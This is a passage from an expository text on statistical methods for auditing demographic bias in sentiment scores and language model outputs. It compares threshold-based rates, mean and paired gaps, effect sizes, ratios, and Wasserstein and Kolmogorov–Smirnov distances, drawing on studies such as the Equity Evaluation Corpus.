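They also warn against reporting only ratios, which can exaggerate a gap when both rates are low and understate it when both are high. The enthusiasm example shows the second problem. At a cut of 0.3, group B's impact ratio is 84 / 98 = 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet the employer rejects 16% of group B and 2% of group A, so group B applicants are seven times as likely to be rejected as group A applicants.

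Finer classes preserve more of the rating, but they bring back the problem of too few texts in each class. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, ran into this problem with Facebook posts that annotators had rated for valence from 1 to 9. They were testing methods for making a model equally accurate for female and male authors. Several of these methods need classes, so the researchers sorted the posts by valence into equal-sized bins, such as quarters or tenths. One method, which discards posts until men and women are balanced within every bin, left so little training data that the model's predictions had no correlation with the true ratings.

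Four other methods that used the bins did no better than the untreated model. On the study's fairness scale, where 100 means no gap between women and men, they scored between 84.7 and 85.2, and the untreated model scored 85.2. The best method did not use the bins and scored 88.5. Han and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity, which suited a small dataset, so the bins may not explain the others' poor results. The researchers used the bins only for training. They judged fairness by comparing how well the predictions correlated with the original ratings for each gender.

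### How far the verdict moves

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues examined the choice of threshold using 11 datasets with numerical outcomes, none of them about sentiment. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no task at several thresholds. For each threshold, they trained a simple decision tree and measured the gap between two groups' shares of favourable predictions. They counted a gap of up to 10 percentage points as fair.

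In a dataset on how recently people had used cocaine, from 0 (never) to 6 (yesterday), the gap between women and men was 5 points with the cut at the mean, 10.1 points at a threshold from earlier research and 18.1 points at the median. The model was fair, marginally unfair or clearly unfair depending on the cut. The researchers point out that the cuts correspond to different questions. The median separates people who have used cocaine from those who never have, while the threshold from earlier research concerns use in the past year.

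Other datasets were more stable. For students' final grades, the gap stayed below 3 points whether the threshold was the mean or the median. When the researchers tried nine evenly spaced thresholds on each dataset, the results for grades, insurance costs and the severity of Parkinson's disease changed little. The gap varied most in a dataset on mistakes made by older adults, from about 20 points in favour of one group to 70 points in favour of the other. That dataset has only 70 people, so chance may explain much of the variation, but an audit of a small sample of texts would face the same risk.

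Despite these results, they regard classification measures as a valid way to find unfairness in numerical predictions, provided the auditor accepts that cutting the outcome changes the problem. One practical advantage is that classification has conventional limits for what counts as fair, such as the 10 points above, while numerical measures have none. But such a limit means little if the cut is arbitrary. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a risk score for reoffending that runs from 1 to 10, where a 4 and a 5 differ little but the usual cut makes the first "low risk" and the second "high risk".

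### When a cut is right

Cutting the scores at a threshold is appropriate when the deployed system acts on that threshold and the auditor knows its value. Suppose a company sends every message with an anger score above 0.7 to a supervisor. It treats customers at 0.69 and 0.71 differently, even though their scores are nearly identical, and treats customers at 0.71 and 0.99 the same. The cut therefore discards only information that the company also discards. Filippi and colleagues, despite their criticism of the median, agree that an auditor who knows the threshold should treat the task as binary classification.

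Even then, the company's threshold determines which messages count as predicted positives, but not which customers were actually angry enough to need a supervisor. Cutting the human ratings at 0.7 as well would make sense only if both scales meant the same thing, and a classifier's probability of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular intensity. A better approach is to ask annotators directly whether each message should go to a supervisor. Their answers are classes from the start, so FPR and FNR have their ordinary meaning.

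If only ratings are available, the auditor can cut the scores but not the ratings, then plot the share of messages sent to a supervisor against the rating, with one curve per group. This keeps a calm message rated 0.10 distinct from a fairly angry one rated 0.68. Cutting the ratings at 0.7 would make both false positives if they were sent to a supervisor.

The threshold can also vary. If supervisors can handle 50 messages a day, the threshold is the fiftieth-highest score, perhaps 0.6 on a quiet day and 0.8 on a busy one. The auditor should then compare the groups across that whole range, giving more weight to the most common thresholds. A vendor whose customers each set their own threshold needs to compare them across an even wider range. Some uses involve no threshold at all, as when a company averages the sentiment of a year's customer comments about each employee. A drop in one comment's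 score from 0.90 to 0.60 then lowers the employee's average, even though both scores are above a threshold of 0.5.

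## What does a difference in average scores show?

An auditor can test a sentiment system without any threshold by comparing the groups' average scores. Almuzaini and Singh (2022), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models*, take this approach, and their basic measure is the mean score gap:

- Mean score gap = (sum of scores in group A) / n_A − (sum of scores in group B) / n_B

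Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of texts in each group. The gap is in the same units as the score, and its sign shows which group scores higher on average. Calculating it does not require reference scores. Two groups can have the same average but different distributions, as in the example of the two groups of applicants with different spreads.

If the texts form counterfactual pairs, the auditor can subtract within each pair first. With D_i for the score of the group A version of text i minus the score of its group B version, and n for the number of pairs:

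- Paired gap = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) / n

On the same texts, the two formulas give the same number, but pairing makes the estimate far more precise. Suppose an auditor has 100 pairs of sentences that range from furious to delighted, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Within a pair, the scores differ by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the auditor ignores the pairing, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate) is 0.25 × √(2/100) = 0.035, which is too large for the auditor to detect a gap of 0.01. With pairing, the standard error is 0.02 / √100 = 0.002, a fifth of the gap, so the auditor can detect it.

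To judge whether 0.01 is a lot, the auditor can divide it by a standard deviation. Statisticians usually call the result Cohen's d, but there are two standard deviations to choose from:

- d = gap / standard deviation of the scores = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04
- d_z = paired gap / standard deviation of the differences D_i = 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same gap is therefore either negligible or medium, depending on which standard deviation is used. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys in place of people, reports both d and d_z and explains why they differ. A model that shifts every answer by the same small amount gets a large d_z, because d_z measures how consistent a shift is, while d measures how large it is compared with the ordinary variation between texts. If an audit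 reports "Cohen's d" without specifying the standard deviation, readers cannot tell which one it is.

### What a pair holds constant

A consistent score difference within counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the word naming the group, must come from how the system handles that word. A difference in average scores on ordinary text can have many causes. For example, if one group of customers stayed in worse hotels, their reviews should score lower, and a system that gave both groups the same average would be wrong.

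Asking a language model the same questions about different groups does not solve this problem, because the answers can differ in subject. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, asked three versions of ChatGPT 14 questions, such as a request to describe a successful entrepreneur. Each question had eight versions naming a racial or ethnic group and one naming none, for a total of 378 answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment ranged from 0.27 for Middle Eastern subjects to 0.60 for European ones. But answers about Middle Eastern or Indigenous Australian people are likely to mention conflict or colonisation, and an accurate account of these is negative without being prejudiced.

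The statistical evidence was weak too. The differences between groups were barely significant (p = 0.042) and were no longer significant when Guidetti and Ryan replaced the scores with ranks (p = 0.145). After correction for the number of comparisons, no two groups differed significantly. Guidetti and Ryan conclude that the results do not show that ChatGPT evaluates racial groups differently.

Even when two sentences differ only in the word that identifies the group, their scores may differ because the wording changed, not because the group did. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping the gender in descriptions of patients changed a language model's diagnosis 15% of the time, and that paraphrases that kept the gender the same changed it almost as often. An auditor of a sentiment system should therefore also measure how much the score changes when an irrelevant word is replaced, and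 treat only the difference beyond that amount as evidence about the group.

A single name may also have associations beyond those of its group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the only apparent pattern in four models seemed to come from a single name. Using several names per group reduces this risk.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

In the best-known study of paired gaps, Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven sentence templates for their Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four do not, as in "I saw my mom in the market". Each template has a slot for a person, filled by one of 60 expressions: ten matched pairs such as "my sister" and "my brother", and 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans. With 20 emotion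 words for each of the seven templates, the corpus has 7 × 20 × 60 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences. The sentences have no reference scores, so researchers can use the corpus to tell whether a system treats two sentences differently, but not which score is right.

Fifty teams in the 2018 competition supplied 219 sets of predictions for valence and for the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness, all on scales from 0 to 1. The organisers also asked them to run their systems on a second test set of unknown origin and revealed its purpose only afterwards, so the teams could not tune their systems to it.

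There are 144 combinations of template and emotion word, counting each of the four templates without an emotion word as one combination. For each combination, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made ten gender comparisons between matched expressions and one between the average scores for female and male names, for a total of 1,584. They also made one race comparison for each combination, between the average scores for the 20 African American names and the 20 European American names, for a total of 144.

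They then applied a paired t-test to each system. The test statistic is the paired gap divided by its standard error:

- t = paired gap / (standard deviation of the differences / √n) = d_z × √n

Testing 219 systems for both gender and race meant 438 tests, of which about 22 would raise a false alarm at the 5% level even if no system had a gap. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore counted a gap as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. The table gives the number of systems with significantly higher scores for each group:

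| Task | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender gap | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |

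Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy and lower valence, for sentences with African American names, which fits a stereotype. The competition's training data do not seem to explain this pattern, because a simple baseline trained on those data alone showed only small race gaps, and these ran in the opposite direction on every task except joy.

Among systems with a significant gap, the average shift was small, at most 0.03 (3% of the scale), but the largest shift for a single pair was 0.34. In a queue of complaints ordered by anger, a shift of 0.03 swaps customers whose scores were already close, while a shift of 0.34 could move a customer past much of the queue. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether the average shifts matter in practice, because that depends on the application.

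### Shifts that cancel out

On the four emotion tasks, the systems with no significant gap in average scores were the most sensitive to gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad separately averaged the pairs in which the female version scored higher and those in which it scored lower. For anger, these systems scored the female version 0.042 higher on average in the first group and 0.043 lower in the second, so the differences cancelled out. The figures for the other three emotions were similar. Systems with a significant gap typically scored the two versions only about 0.02 apart, but more consistently in one direction.

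Choosing the systems that passed the test would thus have given an auditor those whose scores changed most with words such as "sister" and "brother". Most of these systems also predicted the emotions in real tweets poorly. For valence and race, by contrast, the three systems without a significant gap gave scores that differed by only 0.001 to 0.002 within pairs, so the names barely affected their scores.

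To distinguish these cases, an auditor can average the sizes of the differences and ignore their signs:

- Mean absolute shift = (|D_1| + |D_2| + … + |D_n|) / n

Almuzaini and Singh used this measure on 10,000 crime headlines in which they swapped attacker and victim, as in "a man hurts a woman" and "a woman hurts a man". On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean absolute shift was 0.059 for Google's sentiment service, 0.058 for Amazon's and 0.055 for IBM's. These figures do not show whether the services scored violence by women or by men as more negative. A system that reacted erratically to any change of wording would also have a mean absolute shift above zero. Reporting the paired gap alongside the mean absolute shift shows both the direction and the size of the differences.

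### Consistency, size and significance

Three invented systems, each tested on 1,584 pairs, show how the statistics can disagree:

| System | Shifts | Paired gap | Mean absolute shift | d_z | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 in half the pairs, none in the rest | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Q | 0.04 up in half the pairs, 0.04 down in the rest | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.30 in one pair in 20, none in the rest | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.23 | 9 |

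At the strict significance level that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used, a gap is significant if t is above about 3.9. System P has by far the most significant gap, although it never moves a score by more than 0.02. System R has a much lower t but is probably the most worrying of the three, because it moves a few people's scores by nearly a third of the scale. System Q changes every score, but its gap is not significant.

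Because t grows with the square root of the number of pairs, any nonzero gap becomes significant with enough pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, a gap of 0.002 is significant with 1,584 pairs. With few pairs, even a larger gap may not be significant. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated their gender analysis on the sentences without emotion words, they had only 44 comparisons. The number of valence systems without a significant gap rose from 5 to 31, although the average gaps were slightly larger than on the full set.

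The 1,584 comparisons also provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. If "my wife" shifts a system's score in one sentence, it will probably do so in many of the 144 sentences that contain it, but the t-test treats each as independent evidence. The p-values therefore probably overstate the certainty of some of the gaps.

A confidence interval is more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", because the auditor can compare it with the smallest gap that would matter in practice. An interval from 0.001 to 0.003 shows a real but trivial gap. One from −0.10 to 0.12 shows no detectable gap, but it does not rule one out. The study of pain management makes this point about its own results, since its intervals for decisions about opioids could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

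### Differences and ratios

An auditor could also divide one group's average by the other's, as New York's impact ratio does with scoring rates. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, compared the two approaches for classifiers. With M₀ and M₁ for a measure such as the false positive rate in two groups, they define unfairness in two ways:

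- Difference: ε_d = |M₁ − M₀|
- Ratio: ε_r = 1 − the smaller of M₁/M₀ and M₀/M₁

If one group has a false positive rate of 1% and another has 2%, the rates differ by only one percentage point, but the second group gets false alarms twice as often. The difference measure, ε_d, is 0.01, and the ratio measure, ε_r, is 0.5. Yeh and colleagues prove that ε_r equals ε_d divided by the larger of the two rates. Since no rate exceeds 1, ε_r is never smaller than ε_d. A limit on ε_r therefore also limits ε_d, but ε_d can be small when ε_r is large. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. When they asked five sets of authors why they had used differences, all five said they had followed earlier work.

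Their recommendation does not extend to sentiment scores, because the proof assumes values between 0 and 1, and many sentiment scores can be negative. Even when they cannot, a ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Here are the same two averages on three common scales:

| Scale | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference | Difference as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.10 | 5% |
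| 0 to 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 to 9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 5% |

On the first scale, a ratio of −1 makes ε_r equal to 2, which has no sensible interpretation. On the other two, the groups would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. The difference is proportional to the length of the scale, so dividing by that length gives 5% on all three. Both standardised gaps also stay the same.

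Reversing the scale causes a similar problem. If the average positivity is 0.10 for one group and 0.20 for the other, the ratio of the lower average to the higher is 0.50. If the auditor measures negativity instead, the averages become 0.90 and 0.80, and that ratio is 0.89.

A ratio is meaningful only if zero means none of the quantity, as it does for a false positive rate. The bottom of a valence scale means extreme negativity, not an absence of valence. An anger intensity scale comes closer, but in the 2018 competition 0 meant the least anger, which is not necessarily none. For sentiment, a difference in average scores is a safer default than a ratio, provided the auditor states the scale.

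### Recent audits of language models

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports the intensity scores that several language models, used as sentiment systems, gave to sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Across nine anger words, the smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored male versions an average of 3.6 points higher than female versions. For one of those words, "displeasing", male versions scored 67 and female versions 43, and without it the gap falls to 1.1 points. The model's answers were also partly random, so the average is weak evidence of a consistent difference.

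More often, auditors have a language model write something and measure the sentiment of the text with a separate tool, usually VADER. The tool's faults can look like bias in the model. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model 30 questions about careers, introducing the user as one of eight kinds of person, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, Llama's answers to older immigrant women averaged 0.20 lower than its answers to younger immigrant men (95% interval from −0.38 to −0.01, p = 0.047) and 0.24 lower than its answers to younger US-born men (p = 0.070). GPT-4's largest gap was 0.12 (p = 0.164).

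A gap of 0.20 is a tenth of the scale and would be substantial if it were real. But eight identities allow 28 comparisons per model, and at the 5% level, one or two of these would be significant on average even if identity made no difference. A correction like Kiritchenko and Mohammad's would require a p-value below 0.002. The researchers generated only one answer per question and identity, so they could not measure how much the sentiment varies when the same person asks the same question twice. They describe their findings as exploratory, and the result justifies repeating the test with more questions.

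Better-supported gaps can still be hard to interpret. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models continue the opening words of Wikipedia articles, with ten continuations for each of thousands of openings. Continuations about African Americans scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher on VADER's scale than those about European Americans, but a classifier for toxic language also found significantly more toxicity in those about African Americans. An auditor who looked only at mean sentiment would have concluded that the models slightly favoured African Americans and missed the difference in toxicity. The openings also concern different people, so either gap could partly reflect the subject matter.

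*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models write explanations of unfavourable decisions, such as a refusal of credit. It scored sentiment as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total of both. Six gaps between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the largest reported gap, one model's explanations averaged 0.29 for younger students and 0.42 for older ones when the model was given their age. The averages were positive even though the news was bad, partly because words that simply described the data counted as sentiment. The level of a score therefore means little by itself, and comparisons are valid only within a dataset.

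When there are many groups, some auditors measure spread instead of the gap between two averages. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to explain recent news to people with 42 different identities, and measured how far the VADER scores varied across sets of five to nine related identities. The average disparity for each vendor was between 0.49 and 0.54. This figure does not show which identity received the more negative answers. Random variation alone also produces some spread, so zero is not the right benchmark. If a model ignored identity and its scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected difference between the highest and lowest of seven scores would be 0.27. News can also affect groups differently, and Haque and colleagues treat high values only as a signal for human review.

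The largest of these audits found almost no gap in mean sentiment. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise invented résumés for real job advertisements, changing only the applicant's name to suggest one of eight combinations of race and gender. Across 928,568 summaries, the largest difference between any two groups' average VADER scores was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The differences were still statistically significant for two of the models. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found a gap twenty times as large, but it was barely significant because it came from 30 pairs.

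With so many summaries, the audit is strong evidence that these models did not write noticeably more warmly, on average, about any of the eight groups. Names could still have made a difference to individuals. Each summary ended with a sentence on how well the applicant suited the job, and Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to score how far this sentence presented the applicant as taking the initiative. One applicant for a chief executive's job scored 0.08 with an Asian woman's name and 0.90 with a Black man's.

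The researchers then had language models rate applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini received only the final sentences, its ratings of the same applicant under eight names differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it received the résumés themselves. No group received consistently higher or lower ratings based on the final sentences, so the differences largely canceled out in the averages.

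Much of this instability was not specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in the final sentence's wording, rerunning the model with the same name also caused one. But an applicant who loses an interview this way is still harmed, even if another applicant with a similar name benefits.

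## How can whole distributions of scores be compared?

Two groups can have the same average score but different shares of scores above nearly every threshold, like the applicants whose scores had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proposes requiring demographic parity at every threshold, which it calls strong demographic parity. This is the independence criterion applied to the score. Real groups never match exactly, so an auditor needs a measure of how far apart their distributions are.

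### Averaging the gap over every threshold

On a scale from 0 to 1, a text that scores 0.7 is above 70% of the possible thresholds. The average of P(S > t) over all thresholds is therefore the average score, and the average gap between two groups, with scores S_a and S_b, is the mean score gap:

- Mean score gap = average over t of [P(S_a > t) − P(S_b > t)]

In this average, thresholds that favour A cancel thresholds that favour B. Taking absolute values first prevents this and gives the Wasserstein-1 distance:

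- Wasserstein-1 distance = average over t of |P(S_a > t) − P(S_b > t)|

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model scores four people in group A at 0.4 and a fifth at 0.9, and scores all six people in group B at 0.5. Both groups average 0.5.

| Thresholds | Group A above | Group B above | Gap | Gap × width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
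| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20% | 100% | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a mean score gap of 0. Without the minus sign, it adds up to a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.16.

Statisticians usually define this distance in another way, which explains its nickname, the earth mover's distance. They treat each group's scores as a pile of earth spread along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. For scores on a line, the plan that takes the least work matches the lowest scores in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on up to the highest. In the example, four-fifths of group A moves up by 0.1 and one-fifth moves down by 0.4, so the distance is again 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

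Jiang and colleagues prove that the two definitions always agree. Both measure the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves, which plot the share of scores at or below each value. Vertical strips of this area show the gap in shares at each threshold, and horizontal strips show the gap in scores at each rank. A distance of 0.16 therefore means that the groups' positive rates differ by an average of 16 percentage points across all thresholds, and that aligning the two distributions would change one group's scores by an average of 0.16. On a scale from −1 to 1 the area is twice as large, so the auditor should divide it by 2.

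The Wasserstein-1 distance is never smaller than the absolute gap in mean scores, and the two are equal if the same group has a larger share of scores above every threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* reports results for a neural network that predicted people's incomes from US census data. The mean gap and the distance between racial groups were both 0.075. After training with a fairness penalty, the mean gap fell by 78% to 0.017, but the distance fell by only 67% to 0.025, so an auditor who checked only averages would have overestimated the improvement.

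### The largest gap at any threshold

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap instead of the average one:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = maximum over t of |P(S_a > t) − P(S_b > t)|

For the two groups of applicants, the three measures are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean score gap | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.08 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.16 |

As before, these figures ignore the few scores that would fall outside the scale. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average score difference between applicants matched by rank. Someone z standard deviations from the mean scores 0.5 + 0.1z in group A and 0.5 + 0.2z in group B, a difference of 0.1 × |z|. For a normal distribution, |z| averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the distance is about 0.08. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups above the same threshold. This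 occurs where the groups' density curves cross, at about 0.36 and 0.64. At 0.64, 8% of group A and 24% of group B are above the threshold, so the distance is about 0.16.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) splits the Wasserstein-1 distance into two parts, one from thresholds that favour the first group and one from thresholds that favour the second. The parts add up to the distance, and their difference is the mean score gap. Here group A is ahead at thresholds below 0.5 and group B at those above, and each part is 0.04. An employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants needs to look at the part above 0.5.

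The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance suits an auditor who wants to know the worst disparity a future threshold could produce, but it does not reflect how far apart the scores are. If every text from group A scores 0.50 and every text from group B scores 0.51, a threshold between those scores separates the groups completely, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum. It would also be 1 if every text from group B scored 0.90. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

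Other common distances share this problem. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' answers to survey questions with people's answers on a scale from 1 to 10. It rejects two of these distances, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, because they treat all mismatched categories alike. The Wasserstein-1 distance counts a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" as smaller than a shift to "strongly disagree". Sentiment ratings are ordered in the same way, so this distance suits them too.

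### Scores or ranks?

Researchers disagree about whether a distance should depend on the scale. The *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework* treats this dependence as desirable and gives the example of incomes, where the size of a gap matters as well as who earns more. *Retiring ΔDP* requires a fairness measure to stay the same when the scale is stretched or compressed. The Wasserstein-1 distance does not meet this requirement.

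Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, offer both versions. With F(s) for the share of all texts, from both groups together, that score s or less:

- Raw distance = Wasserstein-1 distance between S_a and S_b / length of the scale
- Rank-based distance = Wasserstein-1 distance between F(S_a) and F(S_b)

The rank-based version also averages the gap over thresholds, but it gives more weight to thresholds where many scores lie. Becker and colleagues, who worked for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, recommend it for comparing models, partly because many models can output either a probability or the number from which they calculate it. Both outputs rank people identically but give different raw distances. A dishonest vendor could also reduce the raw distance without changing anyone's rank, by stretching the parts of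 the scale where the groups are similar and compressing the parts where they differ.

For the applicants, assuming groups of equal size, the rank-based distance is 0.10 and the raw distance is 0.08. In other cases, the choice of distance can change which group appears to have the larger gap. Becker and colleagues trained a model to predict which people earned more than $50,000, then measured the distance between women's and men's scores. The raw distance was larger among high earners than among everyone else (0.161 versus 0.118), but the rank-based distance was smaller (0.107 versus 0.164). The model gave most people low scores, so the rank-based distance put more weight on gaps at the low end.

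For sentiment, the better distance depends on how the company uses the scores. A queue sorted by anger uses only their order, so the rank-based distance fits. A company that averages the scores of a year's comments about each employee uses their values, so the raw distance fits. Ranks can also exaggerate a trivial difference. If group A's scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and group B's between 0.51 and 0.52, the raw distance is about 0.01, but the rank-based distance is 0.50, the highest possible value for two groups of equal size.

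### Bakers and accountants

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare sentiment scores for text written by a language model. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt leads to a distribution of scores, not a single score. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, did the same for an accountant, and scored the results with Google Cloud's sentiment service. The continuations about the baker were generally more positive, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

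They then defined two measures for larger tests:

- Individual measure = average distance between the scores for two versions of the same opening, over all openings and all pairs of versions
- Group measure = average distance between each group's scores and the scores of all groups together

With ten openings and 29 occupations, the individual measure averages 10 × 406 = 4,060 distances. The group measure combines all the openings first, so differences can offset each other. If female names lead to warmer text after one opening and male names after another, the combined distributions may match. The group measure also gives smaller values because it compares each group with the combined scores. For two groups of equal size, such as the 17 female and 17 male names Huang and colleagues used, that distance is exactly half the distance between the groups, so a value of 0.04 means the groups are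 0.08 apart.

They also tested ten countries, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland. They chose these countries because their model tended to write the most positive or most negative text about them, so the results exaggerate the differences between countries in general.

The researchers tried two methods of reducing the distances on two models they trained themselves, one on news and one on Wikipedia. Generating thousands of texts at every training step would have taken too much computation, so both methods use the model's internal representation of an opening, the numbers it uses to predict the next words. Embedding regularization replaces a word such as "accountant" with another occupation and penalizes any difference between the two representations. Sentiment regularization passes both representations through a small sentiment classifier and penalizes only the differences that remain,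 so the model can keep other information about the occupation.

Both methods reduced both measures, and stronger penalties usually reduced them further. To check this without a sentiment tool, Huang and colleagues asked people to rate 50 texts for each of four openings. With sentiment regularization, the distance between the ratings of texts about a designer and an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and for Libya and Iceland it fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

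The texts also became less relevant to the prompt. In the news model, 17.9% of continuations about occupations were originally close in meaning to their prompt, according to an automatic measure. This share fell to 14.5% with a weak sentiment penalty, 8.4% with the strongest one and 5.9% with a strong embedding penalty. With an even stronger embedding penalty, one model produced almost the same text for "sheriff" and "designer". A model whose output does not depend on the prompt has a distance of zero, so an auditor should also check relevance. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the loss of relevance.

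### When the scoring tool is biased

A distance between the scores of two sets of generated texts can come from the scoring tool instead of the language model. For example, a tool might score any sentence containing "accountant" 0.05 too low. If a language model wrote the same sentences about bakers and accountants, changing only the occupation, the distance would be 0.05 even though the model had treated both occupations alike.

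This is a realistic concern, since Kiritchenko and Mohammad found such shifts in most of the sentiment systems they tested. Huang and colleagues therefore used three scorers:

| Scorer | Accuracy on a standard test | Correlation with human ratings of 100 generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's service | Not reported | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on the language model BERT | 92.7% | 0.79 |
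| Count of positive and negative words | 69.6% | 0.67 |

The word counter scores a text as p / (p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative words, or as 0.5 if it has neither. The counter is the least accurate of the three, but its word list contains no occupations, countries or names, so these cannot directly affect the score. The researchers had also used Google's service to label the training data for sentiment regularization, so testing the method with that service alone would have been partly circular.

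All three scorers showed the same general improvement, so one tool's bias is unlikely to have produced it. The distances varied with the scorer. In a short sentence with one opinion word, the word counter can return only 0 or 1, while a classifier might return 0.6. An auditor should therefore not compare distances from different tools.

Researchers still use the measure. Bouchard (2024) includes it in a free software library under the name "counterfactual sentiment parity". *Bring Your Own Prompts*, the accompanying paper, reports it for five models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts. Of the 25 distances, 21 were below 0.03. The largest, 0.137, came from GPT-4o mini on prompts that express an opinion about a group and ask whether the model agrees. The same model scored 0.002 when summarizing conversations, so a low distance on one set of prompts is weak evidence that it will be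 low on another.

Bouchard warns that a classifier's biases can carry over into the results. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found average shifts as large as 0.03 in sentiment systems, so a tool with a similar bias could by itself account for most of these 25 distances. One way to check for this bias is to swap the group words in the generated texts, score them again, and compare the scores within each counterfactual pair.

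### Direction, sample size and accuracy

A distance has no sign, so it does not show which group is at a disadvantage. When Becker and colleagues removed borrowers' sex from the inputs of a credit model, the rank-based distance between women and men who were good risks fell from 0.083 to 0.048. Before the change, 99% of the distance came from thresholds that put women at a disadvantage; afterwards, 93% came from thresholds that favoured them. The smaller distance alone would have looked like a simple improvement. With only 1,000 borrowers, though, the remaining distance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), and so could the reversal.

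Distances are also too high on average in small samples. Chance puts one group slightly ahead at some thresholds and slightly behind at others, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling out. For example, if both groups' scores come from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true distance is 0, but two samples of 50 texts will be about 0.05 apart on average, and two samples of 1,000 about 0.01. This error is far too small to explain the distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants, but it may account for most of the 0.056 that remained in the human ratings, which were based on 50 texts per opening.

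Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that common summaries of the differences between many groups have the same upward bias, and *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) reports this bias for a close relative of the Wasserstein-1 distance. Lum and colleagues also warn against the bootstrap, the usual way to calculate a confidence interval. It draws new samples from the data, and the added noise pushes the estimate up again, so the interval can miss the true value far too often. Becker and colleagues instead use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the group labels many times and check how often the shuffled data produce a distance as large as the real one. The auditor can also use the average distance in the shuffled data to estimate how large a distance to expect from chance alone.

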